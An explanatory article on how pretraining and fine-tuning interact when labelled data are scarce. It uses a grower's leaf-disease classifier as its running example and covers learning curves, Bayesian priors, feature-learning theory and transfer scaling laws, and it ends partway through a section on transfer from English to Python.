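# Why pretraining matters more when fine-tuning data are scarce

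## What do pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute to a model?

Pretraining means training a machine-learning model on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on data for the task it will be used for. The model is nearly always a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Image researchers usually pretrain on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Language researchers pretrain on raw text. For example, BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in masked words.

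Training is split into two stages because labels are expensive. General photographs are plentiful, but leaf photographs with the disease labelled by a plant pathologist are scarce. Suppose a grower wants a network that can tell five conditions apart: healthy, rust, early blight, late blight and a mosaic virus. The grower starts with a network pretrained on general photographs and can supply 5 labelled leaves (one for each condition), 500 or 50,000. Even 50,000 is realistic, since Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, used PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs in 38 classes.

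### From photograph to diagnosis

An image network works in layers, each taking the output of the one before. Early layers respond to colours, edges and blobs, and later ones to features specific to the subject. *Classification of Corn Diseases from Leaf Images Using Deep Transfer Learning* uses this division for maize. The last layer before the output produces the representation, a fixed-length list of numbers that stands for the whole picture. In *A100*, Das, Afreen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on farm photographs, and its representation has 1,024 numbers.

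A classifier turns the representation into a diagnosis. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, keeps a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* for each disease *c*, and computes a score from the representation *z*:

score(*c*) = *w*<sub>c</sub> · *z* + *b*<sub>c</sub>

The model predicts the disease with the highest score. For the grower's five conditions, the output layer has 5 × 1,024 + 5 = 5,125 parameters to set, compared with 73 million weights in the rest of the network.

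The cheapest way to use the labelled leaves is to leave those 73 million alone. An engineer freezes them, runs every leaf through the network, and fits only the 5,125 numbers on the resulting representations. Such a classifier can exploit only what the representation already makes easy to separate, so researchers also use it to measure representations, and then call it a linear probe. (Stronger probes exist, and how to interpret their results is a problem of its own.)

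Full fine-tuning also replaces the final layer, since the old one sorts pictures into ImageNet's categories, but every weight in the network may then change. Mohanty and colleagues let all the layers change from the start, while Das and colleagues trained the new layer alone for a while and then let the rest change too.

Training from scratch uses the same network design and the same leaves but starts from random weights. Because only the starting weights differ, it is the natural control for pretraining.

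Pretraining gives the model its starting weights and, with them, a representation. Fine-tuning teaches the model to link that representation to the names of the diseases. If all the weights can change, fine-tuning also revises the representation.

### How few is few-shot?

An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Survey of Few-shot Learning*). Those N × K examples form the support set, and the images that the model must then classify form the query set. The grower's 5 leaves make a 5-way 1-shot task. The 500 leaves are 100-shot and the 50,000 are 10,000-shot, which nobody would call few-shot. There is no agreed cut-off for few-shot learning. *DExNet* (Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for tomato-leaf results at both 5 and 80 shots.

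People also use "few-shot" for quite different procedures:

- **Few-shot classification** is a kind of test. In some versions the researcher draws many small tasks, each with its own support and query sets, and averages the results. In others, such as *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026), the model gets K random labelled images per class from an ordinary dataset.
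- **Few-sample fine-tuning** is ordinary fine-tuning on a small set, from a handful of examples to about a thousand. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, cut eight language datasets down to 1,000 examples each for this purpose.
- **In-context learning** changes no weights at all. The user puts five leaf photographs and their names into the prompt of a language model that accepts images, adds a sixth photograph, and asks for its name.

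The term "few-shot learning" sometimes refers to fine-tuning. *Plant Disease Detection through Multimodal Large Language Models and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), for example, uses it for the light fine-tuning of a general language model on leaf images, which changes the model's weights. Anyone comparing two few-shot results should check whether each method changed the weights before looking at the scores.

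### What the starting weights hold

"Pretrained structure" is shorthand for the regularities of the data that pretraining has built into the weights and the representation. The term covers several things, each of which can occur without the others.

The most familiar contribution of pretraining is a set of useful features. A network that already detects small brown patches with pale rims does not have to learn to detect them from the grower's leaves.

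Pretraining also affects which images lie close together in the representation. One labelled example of each disease is very useful if rust leaves already lie close together and far from the blights, but almost useless if they are scattered among them. *XAI and Few-shot-based Hybrid Classification Model for Plant Leaf Disease Prognosis* (2026) relies on this grouping, assigning each leaf to the class with the nearest prototype, a point that represents the whole class. In *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to score pretrained models and choose one before any fine-tuning. The score is high when images with the same label have similar features.

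The knowledge gained in pretraining matters most in language models. A model pretrained on agricultural text may already associate late blight with potatoes and tomatoes, an association that a model could not learn from unlabelled leaf photographs alone.

Finally, pretraining supplies the weights from which fine-tuning starts. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) scrambled the pixels of the task images until visual features could no longer help, and training was still faster from pretrained weights than from random ones. They also fine-tuned the same pretrained network twice. Both runs ended in the same region of low error, with no drop in performance along the straight line between their final weights. Runs from random weights ended in separate regions.

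Pretrained weights can also be a poor starting point in some layers. Zhang and colleagues got better results on small datasets when they reset BERT's top layers to random values and kept the pretrained weights only in the lower layers.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of task examples used to train it. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, found that a simple formula fits image classifiers well:

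*e*(*n*) = *α* + *η n*<sup>*γ*</sup>

Here *e* is the error on unseen data, *n* is the number of training examples, and *α* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. *η* sets how much extra error scarcity causes. The exponent *γ* is negative and usually −0.5 in theory, in which case four times the data halves the extra error. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) found a power law for crops and weeds too.

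The table applies the formula to the grower's problem, using invented numbers. All three networks have a floor of 2 per cent and an exponent of −0.5. They differ only in *η*, which is 45 for a network pretrained on farm photographs, 90 for one pretrained on general photographs and 300 for one trained from scratch.

| Labelled leaves | Error, farm pretraining | Error, general pretraining | Error, from scratch |
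|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 42% | 80% (chance) |
| 500 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| 50,000 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% |

The two pretrained networks start 20 points apart. At 500 leaves the gap is 2 points, and at 50,000 it is 0.2. (The first row is a cartoon. Hoiem and colleagues found that the formula fails below about 25 examples per class, and for the network trained from scratch it would give an impossible error of 136 per cent.)

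The gap closes only because both networks have the same floor. If the farm network's floor had been 1 per cent, the gap would have settled at about one point, however many leaves the grower collected. Whether the gap between two real models closes therefore depends on whether fine-tuning takes them to the same floor, which depends on how much of what a model learns in pretraining it can also learn from the task data.

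Real curves flatten in the same way. In Ahmed and colleagues' tomato-leaf experiments, accuracy rose from 89.1 per cent with 5 images per class to 92.5 per cent with 10 and 94.1 per cent with 15. Increasing to 80 images per class added only 4 more points.

### Two gaps, which can behave differently

In the table, the gap between a pretrained network and one trained from scratch shows how much pretraining helps, and the gap between two pretrained networks shows how much the choice of pretraining matters. In this invented case, that choice hardly matters by 50,000 leaves, but the network trained from scratch still makes about 40 per cent more errors than the one pretrained on general photographs.

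Das and colleagues compared a model pretrained on farm photographs with one of the same design pretrained only on ImageNet, using a task with 44 plant-disease classes. After full fine-tuning on 418 labelled images, the farm model scored 86.1 per cent and the ImageNet model 83.9. On about 4,200 images the scores were 95.9 and 94.8, and on the full training set of 41,595 they were 99.02 and 99.00, a difference of one image in a test set of 5,200. Because the farm model itself started from the ImageNet weights, this near tie is weaker evidence than one between unrelated models would be. Deshpande and colleagues compared thirty pretrained models and likewise found that a good choice brought large gains at 5 and 20 shots and modest ones on full datasets. Cassava leaves were an exception, where some models still beat the ImageNet one with all the labels.

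The gap between pretrained models and those trained from scratch often closes less as the training set grows. When Mohanty and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on about 10,900 PlantVillage leaves, it reached 97.4 per cent accuracy with pretraining and 91.3 without. On about 43,400 leaves, it reached 99.3 and 97.8. The gap fell from 6 points to 1.5, but the network trained from scratch made roughly three times as many errors as the pretrained one at both sizes. Accuracies near 100 per cent have little room to differ, so a shrinking gap in points can overstate how far two models have converged. The gap that Das and colleagues measured on their full training set closes by both measures.

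The gain from pretraining also depends on the network's design. Mohanty and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, which is deeper than AlexNet but has about 5 million weights to AlexNet's 60 million. On the same 10,900 leaves, GoogLeNet reached 98.2 per cent with pretraining and 94.3 without, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 6 for AlexNet.

Networks trained from scratch can sometimes catch up with pretrained ones if they train for longer. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) showed this in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* for networks that locate objects in images. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) found that training from scratch took about 17 times as long on average. A comparison that gives both networks the same short schedule therefore measures how quickly each learns as much as how well it can eventually perform.

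### The thesis

Capacity, the range of functions that a classifier or network can fit, also affects the gap between pretrained models. When Das and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear probe on the same 41,595 images, the farm model kept a lead of 0.97 points. Fine-tuning the same pretrained models on those images, which let the whole network adapt, cut the lead to 0.02. Kornblith and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the ImageNet training settings, which mattered a great deal for classifiers on frozen features but only a little after fine-tuning. The benefit of extra capacity depends on having enough data, though. On sets of 47 to 800 images, their simple classifiers on frozen features did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

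Differences between pretrained models show clearly when a task supplies few labelled examples, because most of what the finished system can do has to come from pretraining. The differences shrink as examples accumulate, and they shrink further when the part being trained has enough capacity to learn what pretraining left out. That part may be the whole network, under full fine-tuning, or a powerful classifier on a frozen representation. With enough examples and capacity, the differences may disappear. Pretraining can still matter at that point, because a model trained from scratch can lag behind even after the pretrained models perform equally well.

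The thesis is also limited to scores on test data that resemble the training data. Mohanty and colleagues' best networks scored above 99 per cent on PlantVillage leaves but about 31 per cent on photographs from other sources. Two models that both score 99 per cent on PlantVillage could still perform very differently on photographs from elsewhere.

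## Why does the starting point count for less as task data grows?

Fine-tuning combines what a model learned in pretraining with what it learns from labelled examples. Pretraining contributes the same amount whether there are 5 examples or 50,000, while the examples contribute more as their number grows, so pretraining's share of the result should fall. How fast it falls, and whether it ever reaches zero, is less obvious. Researchers have studied this by treating pretraining as a Bayesian prior, by counting the quantities that the task data must determine, and by working out how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

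### Pretraining as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before any data come in, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Take a single unknown number *θ*, say the weight that the rust score should give to a feature that responds to orange spots. Pretraining suggests that *θ* lies near some value *μ*, with variance *τ*². Each labelled leaf then supplies a noisy measurement of *θ*, with variance *σ*². (A real leaf supplies nothing so direct, but the simplification makes the algebra exact.)

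If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule weights each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has precision 1/*τ*², and the average *ȳ* of *n* measurements has precision *n*/*σ*². The resulting estimate is

estimate = (*μ*/*τ*² + *nȳ*/*σ*²) / (1/*τ*² + *n*/*σ*²)

Multiplying top and bottom by *σ*², and writing *s* for the ratio *σ*²/*τ*², gives

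estimate = [*s*/(*s* + *n*)] *μ* + [*n*/(*s* + *n*)] *ȳ*

The weight on the prior is *s*/(*s* + *n*), so the prior counts for as much as *s* labelled examples. With *s* = 10, the weight is 0.67 at *n* = 5, 0.09 at *n* = 100 and 0.01 at *n* = 1,000. If two pretrained models have the same *s* but different starting values, 4 and 1, their estimates differ by 2 after the same 5 examples and by 0.03 after the same 1,000.

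The ratio between the errors of two estimates could stay large even as the difference between the estimates shrinks, so the errors need checking too. If the prior value is wrong by *b*, the expected squared error of the estimate is (*s*²*b*² + *nσ*²)/(*s* + *n*)². The table uses *s* = 10 and *σ*² = 1, and includes a column with no prior as a stand-in for training from scratch.

| Examples | Prior exactly right | Prior wrong by 1 | No prior |
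|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.467 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.0083 | 0.0165 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00098 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |

With 5 examples, the misleading prior produces 21 times the error of the correct one and does worse than no prior. With 1,000, it produces 10 per cent more error than the correct one. The error due to a wrong prior falls roughly as 1/*n*², while the error due to noise falls as 1/*n*, so noise soon accounts for nearly all the error in every column.

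How quickly the prior loses influence depends on the size of *s*. A prior with *s* = 1,000 would still carry half the weight at 1,000 examples. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) built a prior for new tasks by fitting a normal distribution to the weights around a pretrained image network's solution. Pretraining on a huge dataset makes that distribution very narrow, which overstates the certainty about the best weights for a different task. They therefore multiplied the prior's variance by a factor chosen on held-out data, which divides *s* by the same factor in the formula above. Too small a factor hurt accuracy much more than too large a one. Their prior beat ordinary fine-tuning, with the largest relative gains at intermediate dataset sizes. With plenty of task data, the gap between the methods narrowed but did not close.

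Ordinary fine-tuning has no such prior and uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues point out that good optimisation should end in the same place wherever it starts, apart from ties between equally good solutions, which are very common in large networks. *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024) compared fine-tuning with and without an explicit prior on five datasets, using 5 to 300 examples per class. The explicit prior gave no gain or a slight loss on two datasets, a gain of 1.5 to 3 points on two others, and a gain of over 8 points on the fifth. So on most of these tasks, starting from the pretrained weights gave most of the benefit of an explicit prior.

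The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends the one-number result to models with many parameters. Under its conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and the prior drops out. *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) explains why: the posterior concentrates on a region so small that the prior is almost constant across it, and a constant factor changes nothing. The conditions are that:

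- the prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the true values, since no amount of data can rescue a prior that excludes them;
- the data can tell the true values from all others;
- the model varies smoothly with its parameters;
- the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the data respond to each parameter, is invertible. Roughly, no change to the parameters leaves the predictions untouched.

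Neural networks break the last condition. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) explains why. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) shows that for models of this kind the posterior does not become normal even with unlimited data.

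The model's size is an obstacle even without that problem. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proved that for a family of models that includes logistic regression, the theorem holds when the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of parameters. Earlier proofs needed the cube. The grower's final layer alone has 5,125 parameters, whose square is about 26 million, and the grower has at most 50,000 leaves. Convergence may well happen with fewer examples than the proof requires, but the theorem is only an analogy for a full network and doesn't guarantee convergence there.

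### Fewer numbers to learn

Pretraining also changes how many coefficients a model must estimate from the task data. Suppose the task is to predict a quantity from 1,000 independent, normally distributed raw measurements, each of which matters a little. The noise in the outcome has variance 1. The raw approach estimates 1,000 coefficients by least squares. The pretrained approach uses 10 features, each a combination of the raw measurements, and estimates 10 coefficients. These features miss a little of the signal, which adds an error of 0.05 that no amount of task data can remove.

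Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact error for this setting. For *p* features, *n* examples, noise variance *σ*² and missed signal *v*, the excess error (the error beyond the unavoidable noise) is

(*v* + *σ*²) × (1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1)) − *σ*²

With 10 pretrained features and 100 examples, this is 1.05 × (1 + 10/89) − 1 = 0.168. For the raw features, it simplifies to 1,000/(*n* − 1,001), which is valid only when *n* exceeds 1,001.

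| Examples | 10 pretrained features | 1,000 raw features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.168 | no unique solution |
| 2,000 | 0.055 | 1.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.111 |
| 20,800 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

At 100 examples the raw regression has 100 equations for 1,000 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. A common remedy is to take the set with the smallest overall size. By the formula Belkin and colleagues give for this case, that solution misses 90 per cent of the signal and adds 0.11 of error from noise. If the signal has variance 1, the total error is 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting the average. Regression on the raw features becomes more accurate than regression on the pretrained ones only at about 20,800 examples.

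The numbers in this example are invented. A second, poorer pretrained model, also with 10 features but with a fixed error of 0.20, would have an error 0.167 higher than the better model's at 100 examples and still 0.150 higher at 100,000. More data barely narrow the gap because both models can use only their own 10 features. The gap closes when the learner can also use what the features left out, as raw regression does. It passes the poorer model at about 5,950 examples. Das and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a linear probe with full fine-tuning.

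*Representation Transfer Learning via Multiple Pre-trained models for Linear Regression* (2023) gives the general form of the error. With *n* task examples, a model that uses pretrained features spanning *q* dimensions has an error that shrinks as *q*/*n*, plus a fixed error for what those features miss. A model trained from scratch on *d* raw input variables has an error that shrinks as *d*/*n*.

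In both cases the pretrained features arrive ready-made. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out what it costs to learn them in the first place. In their setting a learner sees *T* source tasks with *n*<sub>1</sub> examples each, learns one linear map from *d* raw inputs to *k* features that all the tasks share, and freezes it. It then fits a linear predictor on *n*<sub>2</sub> examples of the new task. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the excess error on the new task is at most a constant times

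*σ*² × [ *kd* log(*κn*<sub>1</sub>) / (*cn*<sub>1</sub>*T*) + (*k* + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*<sub>2</sub> ]

The left-hand fraction is the error from learning the representation. The map contains *k* × *d* numbers, and all *n*<sub>1</sub>*T* source examples help to determine them. The constant *c* measures how well the source inputs cover the kinds of variation in the new task's inputs, so a small *c* raises the error. *κ* compares the largest and smallest amounts of variation in any direction of the inputs, and matters little because it is inside a logarithm. The right-hand fraction is the error from fitting the new task's *k* numbers to *n*<sub>2</sub> examples, with a small addition for the chance of an unlucky sample. Learning the task from scratch would give an error of about *d*/*n*<sub>2</sub>, so with *d* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, pretraining cuts the new task's part of the error a hundredfold.

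The bound rests on strong assumptions. The same representation must suit every task exactly. The source tasks must be diverse enough to exercise all *k* features, because a feature that no source task needs won't be learned. Each source task needs many more than *d* examples, and at least about as many as the new task has. Du and colleagues also proved a version for non-linear representations, including neural networks. It replaces *kd* with a measure of how complex the family of possible representations is, keeps the *k*/*n*<sub>2</sub> term, and requires all tasks to draw their inputs from one distribution.

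The left-hand fraction does not contain *n*<sub>2</sub>, so if one model was pretrained on less data than another, its extra error remains as long as the representation stays frozen. This theory explains the large advantage at small *n*<sub>2</sub> very well, but it does not predict that two pretrained models will converge.

In other results, the few-shot advantage looks even larger. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) studies two-stage training on *d*-dimensional inputs, where the new task depends on a single direction that pretraining can discover. After about *d*² pretraining examples, the number of task examples needed to start learning did not grow with *d*. With only about *d* pretraining examples, the learner needed about *d*³ task examples, or a million when *d* = 100.

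Zhang and Cao (2024), in *Understanding the Benefits of SimCLR Pre-Training in Two-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied toy images made of two patches, one containing the signal that determines the label and the other only noise. SimCLR pretrains a network on unlabelled images by teaching it to give similar outputs to two altered versions of the same picture. Let *r* be the ratio of signal to noise. Direct training needs about 1/*r*<sup>*q*</sup> labelled images, where *q* is a constant above 2. After pretraining on about 1/*r*² unlabelled images, the number of labelled images needed no longer depends on *r*. If *r* is 0.1 and *q* is 3, direct training needs roughly 1,000 labels and the pretrained network needs a handful, ignoring constants and logarithms. This setup favours pretraining, because the altered version of each picture keeps the signal and replaces all the noise, which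 no real alteration of a leaf photograph could do. Even so, the advantage runs out beyond those 1,000 labels, because direct training then succeeds too.

In some theories, training from scratch never catches up with pretraining. In *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) assumed that some conversion of inputs and outputs turns the pretrained function exactly into the one the task needs. Learning the conversion can then be easier than learning the function. With 10 input dimensions and modest smoothness, their formulas imply that halving the error takes 64 times the data with pretraining and 4,096 times without. The pretrained learner keeps its lead however much data there is, because the assumption sets the fixed error to zero. The results in the regression example depended on that error being 0.05. In the paper's image experiments, pretraining gave better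 results at every dataset size, and the gain was largest when data were scarcest. The paper also reviews proofs that, without the right information about how the source relates to the task, transfer may do no better than learning from the task data alone.

For full fine-tuning, *Improved Fine-Tuning by Better Leveraging Pre-Training Data* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound that does predict convergence between good and poor starting points. It measures the mismatch between pretraining and task by Δ, the largest difference between the gradients of the two objectives (the directions in which each would push the weights). The pretrained model's excess error is at most of order Δ² before fine-tuning and at most of order log(*n*Δ²)/*n* after fine-tuning on *n* examples. For two pretrained models with Δ² of 1 and 100, the bounds differ by a factor of 100 before fine-tuning and by a factor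 of 1.5 at 10,000 examples. Liu and colleagues offered this as an explanation of the finding by He, Girshick and Dollár that detectors trained from scratch can catch up with pretrained ones. Because these are only upper bounds, the real gap could be smaller than they suggest or could close in a different way.

### How far training moves the weights

Why should full fine-tuning escape the limits of the pretrained features when a linear probe cannot? The answer lies in what happens to the network as its weights move. Close to the pretrained weights *w*<sub>0</sub>, its output for an image *x* changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights:

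*f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*) ≈ *f*<sub>*w*0</sub>(*x*) + ∇*f*<sub>*w*0</sub>(*x*) · (*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub>)

The gradient ∇*f*<sub>*w*0</sub>(*x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change per unit change in each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the entries of this gradient, one for each weight. Pretraining fixed all of these features before fine-tuning used any labelled leaves. While the approximation holds, full fine-tuning is linear regression on pretrained features, with many more of them than the 1,024 in the representation.

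Deshpande and colleagues based their method of choosing between pretrained models on this approximation. Under it, the speed of learning depends on the neural tangent kernel, a table of similarities between the training images computed from their gradients. Any pattern of labels breaks down into components, each with a strength *λ* in that table, and the squared error along a component shrinks by the factor exp(−2*ηλt*), where *η* is the learning rate and *t* the training time. When *ηt* reaches 2, a component with *λ* = 1 has 2 per cent of its error left, while one with *λ* = 0.01 has 96 per cent left. A network whose gradients already group rust leaves together learns "rust" almost at once, while another might hardly have begun, and the difference comes entirely from pretraining.

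The approximation fails once the weights have moved far enough for the gradients themselves to change, because the network is then building new features. Researchers call this behaviour rich, or feature learning, and call the near-linear behaviour lazy. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether the tangent kernel changes noticeably during training, and adds a stricter test of whether the kernel becomes better aligned with the task. Deshpande and colleagues note that fine-tuned weights usually stay close to where they started. Fitting five leaves takes only a slight adjustment. A large and varied set takes longer to fit and moves the weights further, so the network has more opportunity to replace features that pretraining learned badly.

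Factors other than data volume can keep a network lazy, including large starting weights and a mismatch in weight size between layers, according to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024). Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences for fine-tuning in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They used a deliberately simple network, where each input has its own pair of weights and the output is a weighted sum. After pretraining, they kept the first layer, reset the second to a chosen size, and trained until the network fitted the task data perfectly. When examples are few, many solutions fit perfectly, and training lands on the one that minimises a penalty set by pretraining. In some settings, the penalty is small for using an input that mattered a lot in pretraining and large for using one that did not.

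They found four kinds of behaviour, depending on the sizes of the starting weights:

| | Pretraining affects the result | Pretraining has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Lazy** | reuses old features with little change | spreads its solution over all features |
| **Rich** | reuses some old features and refines them | learns a small set of new features |

A network provably cannot depend fully on its pretrained features and also have the strongest possible tendency towards solutions that use few features. The best balance between the two depends on how much the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks have in common.

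In this simple network, pretraining stops mattering once there are as many noise-free examples as inputs, because only one solution then fits the data and the penalty no longer affects the result. With fewer examples, many solutions fit, and the only effect of pretraining is on which one is chosen. In the right-hand column of the table, however, the differences between pretrained models vanish even with few examples. A small gap in a few-shot test could therefore mean either that the models are equally good or that the settings erased the effect of pretraining.

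Anguita and colleagues tried the same controls on a ResNet, a common image network. They pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned on the other two, repeating this for fifty random splits. Smaller starting weights in the early layers improved results on the new classes, as the theory predicts, and a smaller reset of the final layer helped at intermediate sample sizes. The settings did not always rank in the same order, and the experiments did not control how many features the old and new classes shared. The results support the idea that starting sizes matter, but they are a weak test of the four-way division.

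### Where the argument can fail

The starting point can still matter with plenty of task data if the weights cannot move far from it. Freezing a layer is equivalent to a prior with zero variance, so *s* is infinite and the weight on pretraining stays at 1 however many leaves are in the training data. A low learning rate or a short schedule has a similar but weaker effect, because the slow components of the error barely shrink during training. Very heavy pretraining may also make weights hard to move, an effect known as ossification.

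Coverage also matters, because *n* in *s*/(*s* + *n*) counts only the examples that bear on the quantity in question, which can be far fewer than the dataset contains. Suppose the grower photographed all 50,000 leaves on a plain white bench. The photographs provide a lot of information about how rust looks on a white bench, but none about how it looks with wet soil in the frame. For rust with wet soil, *n* is zero and the weight on the prior is still 1, however many bench photographs the grower adds. Two pretrained models could therefore agree almost perfectly on every bench photograph after fine-tuning and still disagree in the field as much as they did before.

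The last difficulty is that many solutions may fit the task data equally well. The grower's network has 73 million weights, and even 50,000 leaves are far too few to narrow these to a single setting that fits. The starting weights help determine which of the remaining settings training reaches. The paired fine-tuning runs of Neyshabur and colleagues, which ended close together, suggest this. Often it makes no difference which one training reaches, because different weights can compute the same function, as the ReLU example shows. It matters when the solutions compute different functions that agree on the task data.

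## How many labelled examples is pretraining worth?

In the one-number Bayesian model, a prior is worth a fixed number of labelled examples. A real network has no such number built in, but an experiment can estimate one. The experimenter trains a network from scratch on increasing amounts of task data and records its learning curve, then fine-tunes a pretrained network of the same design on a smaller amount. The curve shows how much data the network trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. The grower can price that data more easily than a gap in accuracy.

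Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, turned the idea into a formula. Suppose a pretrained network reaches some accuracy after fine-tuning on *n* labelled examples, and a network trained from scratch needs *n̂* examples to reach the same accuracy. The utility of pretraining is

*U*(*n*) = *n̂*/*n* − 1

If fine-tuning on 100 examples matches training from scratch on 500, the utility is 4. For a grower with 500 labelled leaves, pretraining with a utility of 4 would save labelling another 2,000.

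Newell and Deng describe three ways the learning curves of a pretrained network and one trained from scratch can compare. The pretrained network may stay more accurate however many labels both get, in which case the utility becomes infinite once its accuracy exceeds the highest the other network can reach. It may reach the same maximum accuracy with fewer labels. Or the curves may meet while both are still rising, so that pretraining stops saving labels before either network reaches its maximum accuracy.

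### Image networks that catch up

To see which of these happens, Newell and Deng needed far more labels than most real tasks supply, so they rendered their own images of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and aeroplanes, floating in empty space. Most of their 15 datasets had 240,000 images. They pretrained networks on the training images without using the labels. In this self-supervised pretraining, the answers come from the images themselves, as when a network learns to predict how far a picture has been rotated. Then they fine-tuned on increasing numbers of labels and gave the networks trained from scratch the same training time.

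Newell and Deng found that utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero with many, for all four pretraining methods they tried. Networks with and without pretraining usually reached the same accuracy before it levelled off. If pretraining mainly made the training data easier to fit, they reasoned, a network trained from scratch would still struggle with plentiful data, and utility would stay well above zero. Since it didn't, they concluded that pretraining mainly prevents a network from overfitting, or learning accidents of a small training set, which more labels also prevent.

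The experiment favoured pretraining by drawing the pretraining images from the same source as the task images. Its simple images and small standard network worked against pretraining, since harder images and a larger network both raised the utility. The larger network did worse than the small one when trained from scratch on few labels, but better when pretrained. The measure is also undefined where pretraining helps most, because no *n̂* exists if the pretrained network beats the best result achieved by training from scratch.

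Earlier experiments on real photographs had given similar results. Kornblith and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on subsets of several image collections. On FGVC Aircraft, which asks a network to tell 100 models of aircraft apart, training from scratch matched fine-tuning at 1,600 images, or 16 per class. That is surprisingly few, but ImageNet contains hardly any aircraft categories, so it probably taught the network little about the details that distinguish one airliner from another. On other collections, fine-tuning kept its advantage up to larger numbers of images. The networks trained from scratch also needed much longer schedules, so the 1,600 figure measures the labels needed, not the computing time.

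He, Girshick and Dollár trained object detectors from scratch on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 training photographs in which people have marked the position and kind of every common object. With longer training, these detectors caught up with pretrained ones. They still did so when trained on about a tenth of the photographs, but with only 1,000 they finished far behind. The number of photographs understates the supervision, because a COCO photograph has about seven marked objects on average. So 10,000 photographs hold some 70,000 labelled objects, each with a position as well as a name, whereas each of the grower's leaf photographs has one label.

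The answer also depends on how the network that starts from scratch is trained. Augmentation alters the training images, for instance by flipping, cropping or recolouring them, to get many slightly different examples from each labelled photograph. Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, varied the strength of augmentation on COCO. Pretraining helped when augmentation was weak. With strong augmentation, it still helped on a fifth of the labelled photographs but lowered accuracy on the full set. Augmentation and pretraining both teach a network that a cropped or recoloured dog is still a dog, so a network trained with one has less to gain from the other. A comparison with a network trained from scratch on a weak recipe therefore overestimates how many labels pretraining is worth.

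### A law for transfer from English to Python

These image studies show where the curves meet but give no rule for predicting the meeting point. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked for such a rule in language models. They used transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. They trained some models from scratch on Python code. They pretrained others on 24 billion characters of English-language web pages, Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned them on the same Python. Model size and the amount of Python each varied by about four orders of magnitude.

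Python code needs no labels, since a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of one), and the code itself supplies the answer. The unit of task data is therefore the character, and the measure of performance is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For each fine-tuned model, Hernandez and colleagues found how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. Subtracting the Python used in fine-tuning leaves the effective data transferred: the extra Python that pretraining was worth. When task data were scarce, it followed a simple law:

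*D*<sub>T</sub> = *k* × *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>*α*</sup> × *N*<sup>*β*</sup>

- *D*<sub>T</sub> is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- *D*<sub>F</sub> is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- *N* is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- *k* is a constant, 19,000 for transfer from English text to Python.
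- *α* is 0.18 and sets how fast the transferred data grow with the fine-tuning data.
- *β* is 0.38 and sets how fast they grow with the size of the model.

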